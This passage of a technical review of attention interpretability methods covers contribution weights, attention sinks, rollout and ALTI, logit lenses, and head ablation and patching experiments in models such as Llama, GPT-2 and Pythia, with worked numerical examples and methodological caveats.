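Cunningham and Muça Cirone also measured how well parts of the formula predict the whole. They fitted a straight line to millions of contribution weights from Llama 3.1 8B and reported $R^2$, the share of variation the line explains.

| Predictor | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
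| Weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Each predictor in the table is a factor of the contribution it predicts, so multiplying all three would give an $R^2$ of 1 by definition. The table therefore can't show that contribution weights measure importance, only how much information a researcher loses by recording attention weights alone. For later tokens, attention weights explain a little under half of the variation in contribution, and most of the rest depends on direction. For the first token, attention weights explain almost none of the variation.

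The averages show the same gap between attention and contribution. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 0.708 of the attention but had an average contribution weight of 0.142. The gap was smaller in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, where the first token received 0.632 of the attention and had a contribution weight of 0.243. The paper lists identical figures for the 3-billion and 8-billion models, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

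Accounting for value vectors also makes heads look less spread out. With the first token left out, the average entropy in the 8-billion-parameter model was 2.61 nats for attention weights and 2.27 nats for the absolute sizes of the contribution weights. Some tokens that receive attention contribute little, so a head's output depends on fewer tokens than its attention weights suggest.

### Why attention sinks form and what they do

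Researchers usually describe an attention sink as a token that passively absorbs excess attention. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so in this account the head puts any surplus on a token with a short value vector, which adds almost nothing to the head's output. They call this a no-op ("no operation"). BERT's separator tokens fit this description, and Su and colleagues cite several studies that found the same combination of high attention and short value vectors in newer language models.

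Changes to the architecture provide further support. An output gate lets a head scale its own output towards zero, which removes the need for a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that such a gate cut first-token attention to less than a ninth of its previous level in a model with 15 billion parameters. The effect was unclear in the paper's own small models, where average sink attention fell from 0.316 to 0.261 with the gate but ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 across separate training runs without it.

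The contribution-weight study challenges the idea that sinks are merely passive. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vectors had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens' value vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that this opposition helps when a head has nothing useful to attend to. Such a head still gives many tokens a little attention, and their small contributions add up because their value vectors partly share a direction. The sink's contribution would cancel some of the total.

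Their model of a head's output makes this precise. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on the sink, $\tilde v_1$ its projected value vector, $\kappa$ the length of the weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, and $\gamma$ the dot product of that average with $\tilde v_1$. Then

$$\|o\|^2 \approx \alpha^2\|\tilde v_1\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2.$$

Suppose the other vectors have length 1 and the sink's has length 0.2, with the cosines given above. If the head spreads its remaining attention over many tokens, then $\kappa^2 \approx 0.2$ and $\gamma = -0.04$. The output has length 0.45 with no attention on the sink and 0.20 with all of it there. It is shortest, at 0.14, when the sink has a weight of 0.75, so keeping some attention on other tokens can make the output smaller than putting all of it on the sink.

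Cunningham and Muça Cirone found such a minimum in real heads and present it as evidence against a passive sink. However, a minimum below full attention isn't enough to show that the sink opposes the other vectors, because the formula gives one even without opposition. If the sink's vector were perpendicular to the others, $\gamma$ would be 0, and the shortest output would be 0.18, at a weight of 0.83. Opposition lowers the minimum and changes the weight at which it occurs.

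An intervention gives stronger evidence that sinks matter. Progressively shrinking the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, while leaving its attention weights unchanged, steadily raised perplexity. This wouldn't happen if the vector were irrelevant. The result doesn't establish why the model needs the vector, because the sink may also supply a constant that later layers rely on.

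*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and setting these vectors to zero changed little. Blocking attention to those sinks did much more damage, because the attention then had to go to tokens with ordinary value vectors. Other sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position. Setting these to zero substantially changed the model's final representations, but replacing them with the sink vector from another image had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the vector these sinks add is also nearly the same across images.

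Fesser and colleagues also proved a limit on cancellation. If a head gives a sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention and its output is no longer than $\delta$, the sink's own vector can be no longer than

$$\frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $V$ is the length of the longest value vector. With 95% of the attention on the sink, an output of at most 0.05 and $V = 1$, the limit is 0.105. Too little attention remains for the other tokens to cancel a longer vector. Cancellation can therefore matter in heads with a moderate sink weight, while heads that attend almost entirely to the sink can stay quiet only if its vector is short.

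In a vision model, gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 to 0 per image but increased broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. A sink count based on attention alone would have combined these opposite changes.

Two other studies of language models also give reasons not to treat every sink as empty. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sinks with short value vectors from those with long ones, which can dominate a head's output at many positions. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that sinks in models that combine text, sound and video had short keys and values that still had structure. Zeroing the dominant components of the sinks' keys reduced attention to them and lowered performance on two tests. A researcher therefore has to check a sink's value vector before concluding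 that a head attending to it is inactive.

### Following tokens through several layers

All these measures describe one layer. After the first layer, the stream at a position already contains information from other tokens, so attention to the fifth position isn't attention to the fifth word alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input. It averages the attention patterns of all the heads in a layer, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent what the residual stream carries forward, and multiplies the results:

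$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}.$$

Each entry of $R$ is the sum of the strengths of all routes from one input token to one final position, where a route's strength is the product of the weights along it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word with a blank, measured the change in the probability of the right answer, and compared these changes with the scores from rollout and raw attention. In the last layer, the rank correlation with the changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment classifier, they compared both sets of scores with input gradients instead, and both correlations were close to 0.1.

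Rollout gives attention and the residual stream equal weight at every layer. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured the actual proportions in models such as BERT and found that the share from other tokens was well below half. Rollout also weights every head equally, including those that write almost nothing, and it ignores value vectors and MLPs. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects more broadly that attention is only one part of a layer, and that the other parts can greatly change how information mixes.

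Rollout also favours early tokens in causal language models, as Abnar and Zuidema warned, though their own model had no causal mask. Suppose every head in every layer attends evenly to all visible tokens in a three-token text. After two layers, rollout gives the last position's dependence on the three tokens as 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. After 12 layers, it gives 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. The first token can receive information only from itself, so rollout never passes its share to other tokens, and that share grows with each layer. Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can see before applying rollout.

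*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and found large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask. In a test of finding the relevant part of a text, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which suppresses attention to tokens and observes the output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout more modestly, to describe how attention could spread information, and states that rollout doesn't track the exact hidden states.

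A method called ALTI keeps the multiplication across layers but replaces attention weights with better estimates of contribution. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, split the output $y_i$ of each attention block into one vector $T_{ij}$ per input token. These vectors include the residual stream, which belongs to the token's own position, and the block's normalisation. The closer a token's vector is to the full output, the more credit it gets:

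$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ik}\|_1\right)}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. A few extreme components affect this sum less than they affect the vector's ordinary (Euclidean) length.

We can apply the formula to the three-token example, leaving out the residual stream and normalisation. The output's size is $0.36 + 0.17 = 0.53$. The tokens' distances from it are 0.60, 0.21 and 0.33, so their credits before scaling are 0, 0.32 and 0.20, and their final shares are 0, 0.62 and 0.38. The ranking matches that of the contribution weights, but the first token's score no longer shows that it opposes the output, because ALTI would also give 0 to a token that added nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone similarly object that distance can't distinguish vectors that reinforce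 the output from those that oppose it.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT and two related models by deleting the highest-ranked words and measuring the drop in the probability of the predicted class. On short film reviews, the average drop for BERT was 0.317 with ALTI, 0.223 with a leading gradient method and 0.074 with rollout. A separate comparison used the same multiplication across layers and found a drop of 0.30 with distances and 0.134 with vector lengths, so the improvement came largely from the way ALTI scores tokens within a layer. These experiments used classifiers and word-filling models without a causal mask. ALTI also stops before the final classifier, so it can't be used to explain why a model gave one answer over another.

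### Projecting a head's output onto the next-token scores

Direct logit attribution multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix to show which prediction the head supports. The final residual stream is the sum of all the components' outputs, so each component adds its own amount to every logit.

The final normalisation complicates this because it divides the stream by a measure of its size, $\sigma$, which depends on all the components together. The standard solution is to freeze $\sigma$ at the value recorded in the forward pass. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that treating $\sigma$ as a constant turns the normalisation into a linear function without changing the result on that input. Let $u_t$ be the column of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, with the normalisation's other fixed factors included.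 The head's share of that token's logit is then

$$\frac{o_i \cdot u_t}{\sigma_i} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\tilde v_j \cdot u_t}{\sigma_i}.$$

The sum divides the head's effect among the tokens the head attended to. In the three-token example, take $u_t = (1, -1)$ and $\sigma = 1$. The tokens add −0.21, 0.40 and 0 to the logit, for a total of 0.19. The third token has a contribution weight of 0.33 but adds nothing to the logit because its vector is perpendicular to $u_t$.

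The projection can test whether attending to a token raises that token's logit, as the definition of an induction head requires. Elhage and colleagues looked for this copying in the weight matrices of a one-layer model without MLPs and found it in 10 of 12 heads. They also found predictable mistakes. A head that raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because once it attends to "keep", the word's effect on the logits doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

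A head's frozen share can differ from the effect of removing its output. Suppose the final stream is $(3, 4)$, one head wrote $(0, 3)$ of it, and the unembedding vector for a token is $(1, 0)$. If normalisation divides the stream by its root mean square $\sigma$, then $\sigma$ is 3.54 and the token's logit is $3/3.54 = 0.85$. The head's frozen share is 0 because it wrote nothing in the first dimension. Without the head, the stream is $(3, 1)$, $\sigma$ falls to 2.24 and the logit rises to 1.34. The head was therefore lowering the logit by 0.49, entirely by making the stream longer and so increasing $\sigma$.

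Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. The frozen estimate of a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit differed from the true effect by 49% on average. The error fell to zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work with a fixed $\sigma$, which confirms that normalisation caused it.

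To compute a head's exact direct effect in the original model, a researcher only has to subtract the head's output from the final stream and repeat the normalisation and unembedding. Exact effects don't add up to the full logit, whereas frozen shares do, apart from any constant terms. Frozen shares are therefore suitable for dividing up a prediction, and the subtraction is better for judging how much one head matters. Neither method includes a head's effects through later layers. For example, the earlier head that an induction head depends on may have almost no direct effect on the logits, even though the induction head fails without it.

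### Reading earlier layers with the final projection

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the whole stream after layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

At the last layer, the result of this calculation must match the model's real output, so comparing the two is a useful test of the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) ran that check on every prompt. In its 28-layer model, the probability of the target word stayed near zero for the first 22 layers and then rose sharply. The low early values could mean that the model hadn't yet selected the word, or that it represented the word in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

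*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the second possibility is a real concern. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's predictions, averaged over many texts, differed from the average of the model's final predictions by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by just 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125m, the lens's top prediction was often the current input token in more than half of the layers. Belrose and colleagues attribute such failures partly to gradual changes in how the stream represents information from layer to layer.

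The same problem affects projections of individual heads. An early head may write information for a later head or MLP to use, and multiplying that information by the unembedding matrix can produce a list of words unrelated to what the head does. The head's frozen share of the final logit is still calculated correctly, but it may be a poor guide to the head's role.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, replacing $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ before the projection. It was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every depth they compared. But the correction has to be trained, so the tuned lens, like other trained probes, requires more than forward passes.

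Even a corrected reading shows only what a trained lens can extract. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models and concluded that early layers guess common words and later layers refine those guesses. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer but only 33% of the final ones. A lens trained to match the final output would also predict common words wherever the residual stream contained little information, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the model makes guesses.

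For multiple-choice questions, the lens suggested that the model first gathers the valid answer options and later chooses between them. Gupta and colleagues found independent evidence for this by copying the stream from a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question, one layer at a time. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they copied at early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied at later layers. The switch happened at about the layer where the lens had shown the change from gathering options to choosing.

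## Changing attention during the forward pass and measuring the effect

Contribution weights and logit projections break down a calculation that the model has already finished. An intervention changes part of the calculation, and the later layers then run on the changed values. Its effect is the resulting change in a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the correct next token.

| Intervention | What changes | Question |
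|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a head's output becomes zero | Does the model need this head to write anything at all? |
| Mean ablation | a head's output becomes its average over reference prompts | Does the model need what varies in this head's output? |
| Resample ablation | a head's output comes from a randomly chosen prompt | Does it matter that the head processed this prompt? |
| Attention knockout | the score between two positions becomes $-\infty$ | Does one position need to attend directly to the other? |
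| Value zeroing | a token's value vector becomes zero | What does this token supply if the attention pattern stays the same? |
| Activation patching | an activation comes from a run on a chosen, slightly different prompt | Does this activation carry the difference between the prompts? |
| Suppression from layer $k$ | attention outputs become zero in layer $k$ and above | Does the model still need attention after that depth? |

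Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different results for the same head. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose the head in the three-token example, which outputs $(0.36, 0.17)$, has an average output of $(0.3, 0.2)$. Zero ablation removes the whole vector from the residual stream, but mean ablation changes the stream by only $(-0.06, 0.03)$. If later layers rely on the average output, zero ablation will damage the model even though the head supplies little information about this prompt.

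### Two ways to remove a token

Zeroing the first token's value in the three-token example leaves the attention weights at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The head's output becomes $0.2\,(2, 0) + 0.1\,(1, 1) = (0.5, 0.1)$. A knockout instead masks the first token's score before the softmax, which raises the other two weights to 2/3 and 1/3. The output is then $(1.67, 0.33)$, which points in the same direction as the first output but is more than three times as long.

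Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derive the general rule. If a knockout blocks a set of tokens $R$, every remaining weight becomes

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{n \in R} \alpha_{in}}.$$

In the example, the factor is $1/(1-0.7) = 3.33$. A knockout therefore removes one token's contribution and amplifies all the others. The factor is only 1.01 for a token with 1% of the attention, so the two methods hardly differ. It is 20 for a sink with 95%, which helps explain why Fesser and colleagues saw more damage from blocking some sinks than from zeroing their values.

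Some code sets the attention weight to zero after the softmax without rescaling the row. For that query, this has the same effect as zeroing the value. In the example, the altered row sums to 0.3 without rescaling and 1 with it, so the sum shows which version the code uses. In a model with a learned sink, part of the freed attention goes to the sink. With a sink score of 0, the two remaining weights would be 1/2 and 1/4.

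*From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) implements knockouts with hooks that set the chosen attention scores to $-\infty$, and *Instruction Anchor* (2026) edits the causal mask. A fused kernel doesn't expose its scores to a hook, so a researcher has to pass the altered mask to a kernel that accepts one or use standard attention for both runs. Each query must keep at least one visible token, or the softmax divides by zero.

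*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses value zeroing to score each pair of tokens. The method zeroes one token's value vector in every head of a layer and measures the cosine distance between the old and new layer outputs at each position. This leaves the layer's attention weights unchanged, whereas deleting the token from the input would change the queries and keys, and therefore the weights. The researchers tested the score on BERT using sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another, such as "pictures" requiring "do" instead of "does". The score identified the deciding word better than the other methods they compared, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

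The score ignores changes in length. In the three-token example, applying it to the head's output alone gives 0.03 for the first token, 0.79 for the second and 0.02 for the third. The third token scores low despite its contribution weight of 0.33 because removing it mainly shortens the output and hardly changes its direction.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share a value vector, so zeroing it changes the output of all of those heads. To remove a token's contribution to just one head, a researcher can subtract $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ from that head's output.

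### Removing one head

A hook that ablates a head has to act before the output matrix mixes the heads. In GPT-2 small, each layer joins 12 head outputs of length 64 into a vector of 768 numbers. Numbering from zero, head 3 fills entries 192 to 255. The output matrix turns this vector into another of the same length, in which every entry combines contributions from all 12 heads. Zeroing entries 192 to 255 of the new vector causes no error, but it doesn't remove head 3.

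In the earlier two-head example, the first head writes $(0.36, 0.17)$ and the second writes $(-0.36, 0.83)$, so the layer adds $(0, 1)$ to the stream. Removing the first head should leave $(-0.36, 0.83)$. But zeroing the first coordinate of the layer's output, as if it were the first head's slice, leaves $(0, 1)$ unchanged, so the head wrongly appears to do nothing.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared the faulty method with the correct one on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a repeated sequence of four random words, much as in a test for induction heads. Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right word. The two methods' results correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller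 related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

Accuracy was a poor measure of these effects. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the word sequences in the copying task correctly, so removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. On an arithmetic task that Huang used for comparison, accuracy was already 0% and couldn't fall. Log-probability could change on both tasks. Before any heads were removed, it averaged −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic.

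Huang then checked whether the top five heads, now ranked with the correct method, mattered more than heads chosen at random. Huang chose the five using 100 sequences of words and tested them on 100 others. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66.

The comparison used 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029 nats. Another 1,000 random sets also matched the layers of the chosen heads, and their average effect was 0.051 nats. No set in either group reached the chosen heads' effect of 0.412 nats. Huang computes the p-value as $(m+1)/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of random sets and $m$ is the number whose effect is at least as large as that of the chosen heads. With $m = 0$, this gives about 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 sets.

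The experiment did not show convincingly that these heads were specific to copying. Their average effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random sets (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, as planned in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, however, the chosen heads did appear specific to copying (p = 0.001).

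Three of GPT-2's five heads are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads that depend on a head in an earlier layer. They may do early processing that many tasks need. Arithmetic is also a weak comparison task, because its score tracks the probability of answers the model would never have given. The 0.412 nats is an average over heads removed one at a time, so it doesn't show the effect of removing all five together.

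Huang's results suggest a checklist for any head ablation:

1. Confirm that the hook zeroes only the chosen head's part of the output matrix's input, and that taking the hook off restores the original output exactly.
2. Use a continuous measure, such as log-probability, and check that it has room to move in both directions.
3. Choose the heads on one set of prompts and measure their effect on another.
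4. Compare them with many random sets of the same size from the same layers, leaving the chosen heads out of the layer-matched sets.
5. Measure the effect on a different task that the model can do before calling a head specific to the first.
6. Repeat the ablation with mean or resampled outputs, which Huang lists as a check still to run.

Knockout experiments can also use matched controls. Wahba and colleagues used gradients to rank and select heads in six models that describe images, but tested them using only forward passes. Blocking those heads' attention to the image lowered the log-probability of object words by 0.21 to 1.75 nats, depending on the model and dataset. Doing the same to random sets of equally many heads changed it by at most 0.04 nats.

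### Blocking attention over several layers

A knockout in one layer may miss information that reaches the same position in another layer or through an intermediate position. For example, if position 5 can't attend to position 2, it may still get the same information from position 4, which attended to position 2 in an earlier layer. For this reason, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) blocks attention in the last two layers together, using the knockout method that Geva and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Instruction Anchor* normally blocks three neighbouring layers at a time and reports that its results hold for other window sizes.

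Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, carried out a careful knockout study of Laya, a 28-layer model without a causal mask that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model reads each option's score from a marker token placed in front of them. To find out whether the model relied on the name or the description, they moved each name onto another option's description. The table shows how a fine-tuned version of Laya responded on two types of question that they had not used to select components. The last column covers all four question types, with the names in their original places.

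| Attention blocked in every head | Chose the option with the misplaced correct name | Correct with original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its own name, layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its own name, all layers | 1.9% | 90.6% |
| Marker to its own description, layers 14–17 | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the question, layers 14–17 | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Marker to other options, layers 14–17 | 71.9% | 90.3% |

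The last two rows are controls. They block other connections in the same layers and have little effect, so general disruption can't explain the fall to 19.4%. The description row shows that the markers took information from the names and the descriptions in the same layers, and that the names usually had the stronger effect. Blocking layer 16 had the largest effect of any single layer, but a smaller effect than blocking the four-layer window.

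Head ablation would not have shown most of this. Ablating the most influential single head changed the rate by 8.8 percentage points. Removing the ten highest-ranked heads lowered the rate only from 75.0% to 66.9%, while removing ten random heads lowered it to 73.6%. Removing 80 heads lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names fell to 41.9%. The knockout worked better because it removed one connection from many heads and left their other connections intact.

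Khan and colleagues tested the same explanation by patching. They ran the original question, saved the residual stream at chosen positions, and copied it into the run with misplaced names. With $m$ for the correct option's lead over its best competitor, the share of the damage that the patch repaired is

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{misplaced}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{misplaced}}}.$$

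On the question types used for selection, copying the markers' stream restored 4% after layer 12 and 90% after layer 16. Copying the name tokens' stream restored 93% after layer 12 and 17% after layer 20. Both results fit the knockouts. Repairing the markers before the window doesn't help because they still attend to the misplaced names afterward, and repairing the names after the window is too late because the markers have already attended to them. The researchers had expected the markers to attend to the names in the first third of the model, and 9 of their 12 scorable predictions failed. They tested only synthetic questions on one unusual architecture, so the layer numbers don't carry over to other models.

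### Patching between nearly identical prompts

The second prompt determines what a patch tests. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) started with prompts such as "The painting is North of Ali". They changed either the relation, from "North" to "South", or an object that shouldn't affect the answer, from "painting" to "mountain". They then copied activations from the changed prompt into the original run, one head at a time. A head was sensitive to the abstract relation if patches from the prompt with the changed relation altered the output more, and to content if patches from the prompt with the changed object did.

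They used these rankings to choose heads for zero ablation in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, whose mistakes resemble those of people. Removing the content-sensitive heads quickly made the model's pattern of errors less human-like. Removing the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random ones. Patching had identified heads that affect the output, but only the ablation tested whether those heads accounted for the resemblance to people.

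Studdiford and Lupyan averaged over five random sets at each size, as did Khan and colleagues. Five sets give a rough idea of the typical effect, but the smallest p-value Huang's formula can produce with five sets is 1/6.

A useful check on patching code is to copy a run's own activations back into it. The output should stay exactly the same, and in Khan and colleagues' code it did.

### Suppressing attention from a chosen layer onward

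In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) removed the attention outputs from layer $k$ to the last layer of Pythia-410M, for every $k$ from 0 to 23. In this model, the attention block and the MLP in each layer read the same residual stream and add their outputs separately, so the researchers could remove either one and leave the other running.

In the first experiment, they left attention intact at the final position and looked at the next-token predictions after two earlier words in a prompt. Because the model is causal, attention at the final position couldn't affect these predictions. Suppressing attention later generally changed them less. After the word "recognition", the entropy of the prediction changed by 7.77 nats for $k = 1$, 0.97 for $k = 10$ and 0.20 for $k = 23$. After "symbolic", however, the change grew from 0.44 nats for $k = 2$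 to 2.39 for $k = 10$ before falling to 0.11 for $k = 23$.

A general decline is unsurprising, because a later start also removes fewer attention blocks. Starting at layer 1 removes 23 blocks, while starting at layer 23 removes one. Testing whether late attention matters less requires removing the same number of blocks at different depths, as Khan and colleagues did with their four-layer windows.

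A second experiment suppressed either attention or the MLPs at every position, including the last. The table gives results for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when". Rank is where the altered model ranked the token that the unaltered model ranked first.

| First suppressed layer | Rank without attention | Rank without MLPs | Entropy change without attention (nats) | Entropy change without MLPs (nats) |
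|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the choice of the next token depends more directly on the MLPs than on attention. The entropy figures mostly support this, since suppressing the MLPs had the larger effect at every listed depth except layer 0. The ranks support it only for early layers. From layer 12 or 16 onward, removing attention lowered the original top token's rank more than removing the MLPs did.

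The study reports results for only two prompts, although the researchers say others gave similar patterns. It measures the output with single numbers, which can miss large changes. For example, when suppression started at layer 0, the gap between the top two logits after "symbolic" changed by only 0.008, while the entropy rose by 3.84 nats.

The researchers also set no fixed tolerance for calling a prediction stable, and the choice affects the result. If stable means that the entropy stays within 0.7 nats of its normal value, the prediction after "recognition" no longer needs attention from layer 12 onward. With a tolerance of 0.3 nats, it no longer needs attention from layer 20 onward.

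### Activations the model never meets in normal use

Interventions can put a model in a state that never occurs when it runs normally, and the later layers may then behave unpredictably. In the three-token example, masking the first token increases the length of the head's output from 0.40 to 1.70. Some of the effect on the model's answer could come from this unusual length. Huang, and Nishikawa and colleagues, both list such distortions as a limitation of their results.

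Mean ablation usually stays closer to normal activations, but an average can be unusual too. If a head writes $(1, 0)$ on half of all prompts and $(-1, 0)$ on the rest, its mean output is $(0, 0)$, which it never writes. Resample ablation avoids this by using real outputs from another prompt, but those outputs contain information about that prompt. If the replacement contains a different person's name, the model may start to predict that name, and the measured effect then combines removing the right information with adding the wrong information.

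Another method replaces the attention pattern but keeps the prompt's own value vectors. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) made every head attend evenly to all tokens, then repeated the test with each head's average pattern. Both versions gave the same result across 180 small models. In the three-token example, even attention produces an output of $(0.93, 0.37)$, so this replacement can also change the output's length considerably.

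The choice of replacement sometimes makes little difference. When Khan and colleagues removed their ten highest-ranked heads, the rate of following names was 66.9% with mean ablation and 65.0% with zero ablation. But in preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads, so the researchers used zero ablation. They treated a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the removed heads when nothing replaces them.

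A result is more credible when several replacements produce it, but they could all disturb the model in the same way. Comparing the length of the altered residual stream with its usual range can reveal crude distortions, but not an unusual combination of activations that each look ordinary.

### Other components that make up for a removed head

A small effect from ablating a head doesn't prove that the head does little, because later components may compensate for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might have taught it to cope with missing parts. The paper also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If they lower it less when an earlier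 layer stops raising it, this would also hide part of the ablation's effect.

Researchers can estimate compensation by comparing a head's direct effect on a logit with the total effect of removing the head. If a head directly adds 2 to the logit, but the logit falls by only 0.5 when the head is removed, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) used this approach with resample ablation on Pythia-1B and a million tokens of text. To avoid measuring noise, it focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Compensation was common for heads in later layers, but incomplete.

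Some of the compensation can come from the final normalisation alone. Suppose the final residual stream is $(4, 3)$, one head contributed $(2, 0)$ of it, and the logit is the first coordinate divided by the stream's root mean square. The logit is $4/3.54 = 1.13$, and the head's direct share is $2/3.54 = 0.57$. Without the head, the stream is $(2, 3)$ and the logit is $2/2.55 = 0.78$, a drop of only 0.35 rather than 0.57, although no other component has changed its output. Keeping the divisor at its original value removes this effect, so any remaining compensation must come from other components.

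Holding all later layers at their recorded outputs prevents compensation and isolates the head's direct effect. But like direct logit attribution, it leaves out the effects the head normally has through later layers. It also creates another artificial state, since the later layers' outputs would normally change with their inputs.

Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two heads do the same job, removing either one may have little effect while removing both has a large one. A head's importance therefore depends on which other heads are present. Testing heads together can reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of heads removed at once. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and about 481 million sets of five.

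Ablating heads together can also hide their individual effects. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) studied models that hallucinate when an image and a text disagree, and identified some heads that promote these errors and others that resist them. Removing the promoting heads reduced hallucinations, while removing random heads made little difference. Removing equal numbers of promoting and resisting heads together often left the hallucination rate close to or above its original level. Testing only the combined group could have suggested that neither kind of head mattered.

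## What a reading assumes about heads, positions and prompts

Calling a head an "induction head" or a "retrieval head" implies more than a measurement can show. It implies that the head does only one thing, that it behaves on other text as it did on the test prompts, and that attention to a position is attention to the word printed there. Luger and colleagues examined individual heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and found counterexamples to each of these assumptions.

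### One head with several jobs

One of the heads was already known as a line-width head from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how the same model places line breaks in fixed-width text. Line-width heads attend from one line break to the previous one and help compute the line length.

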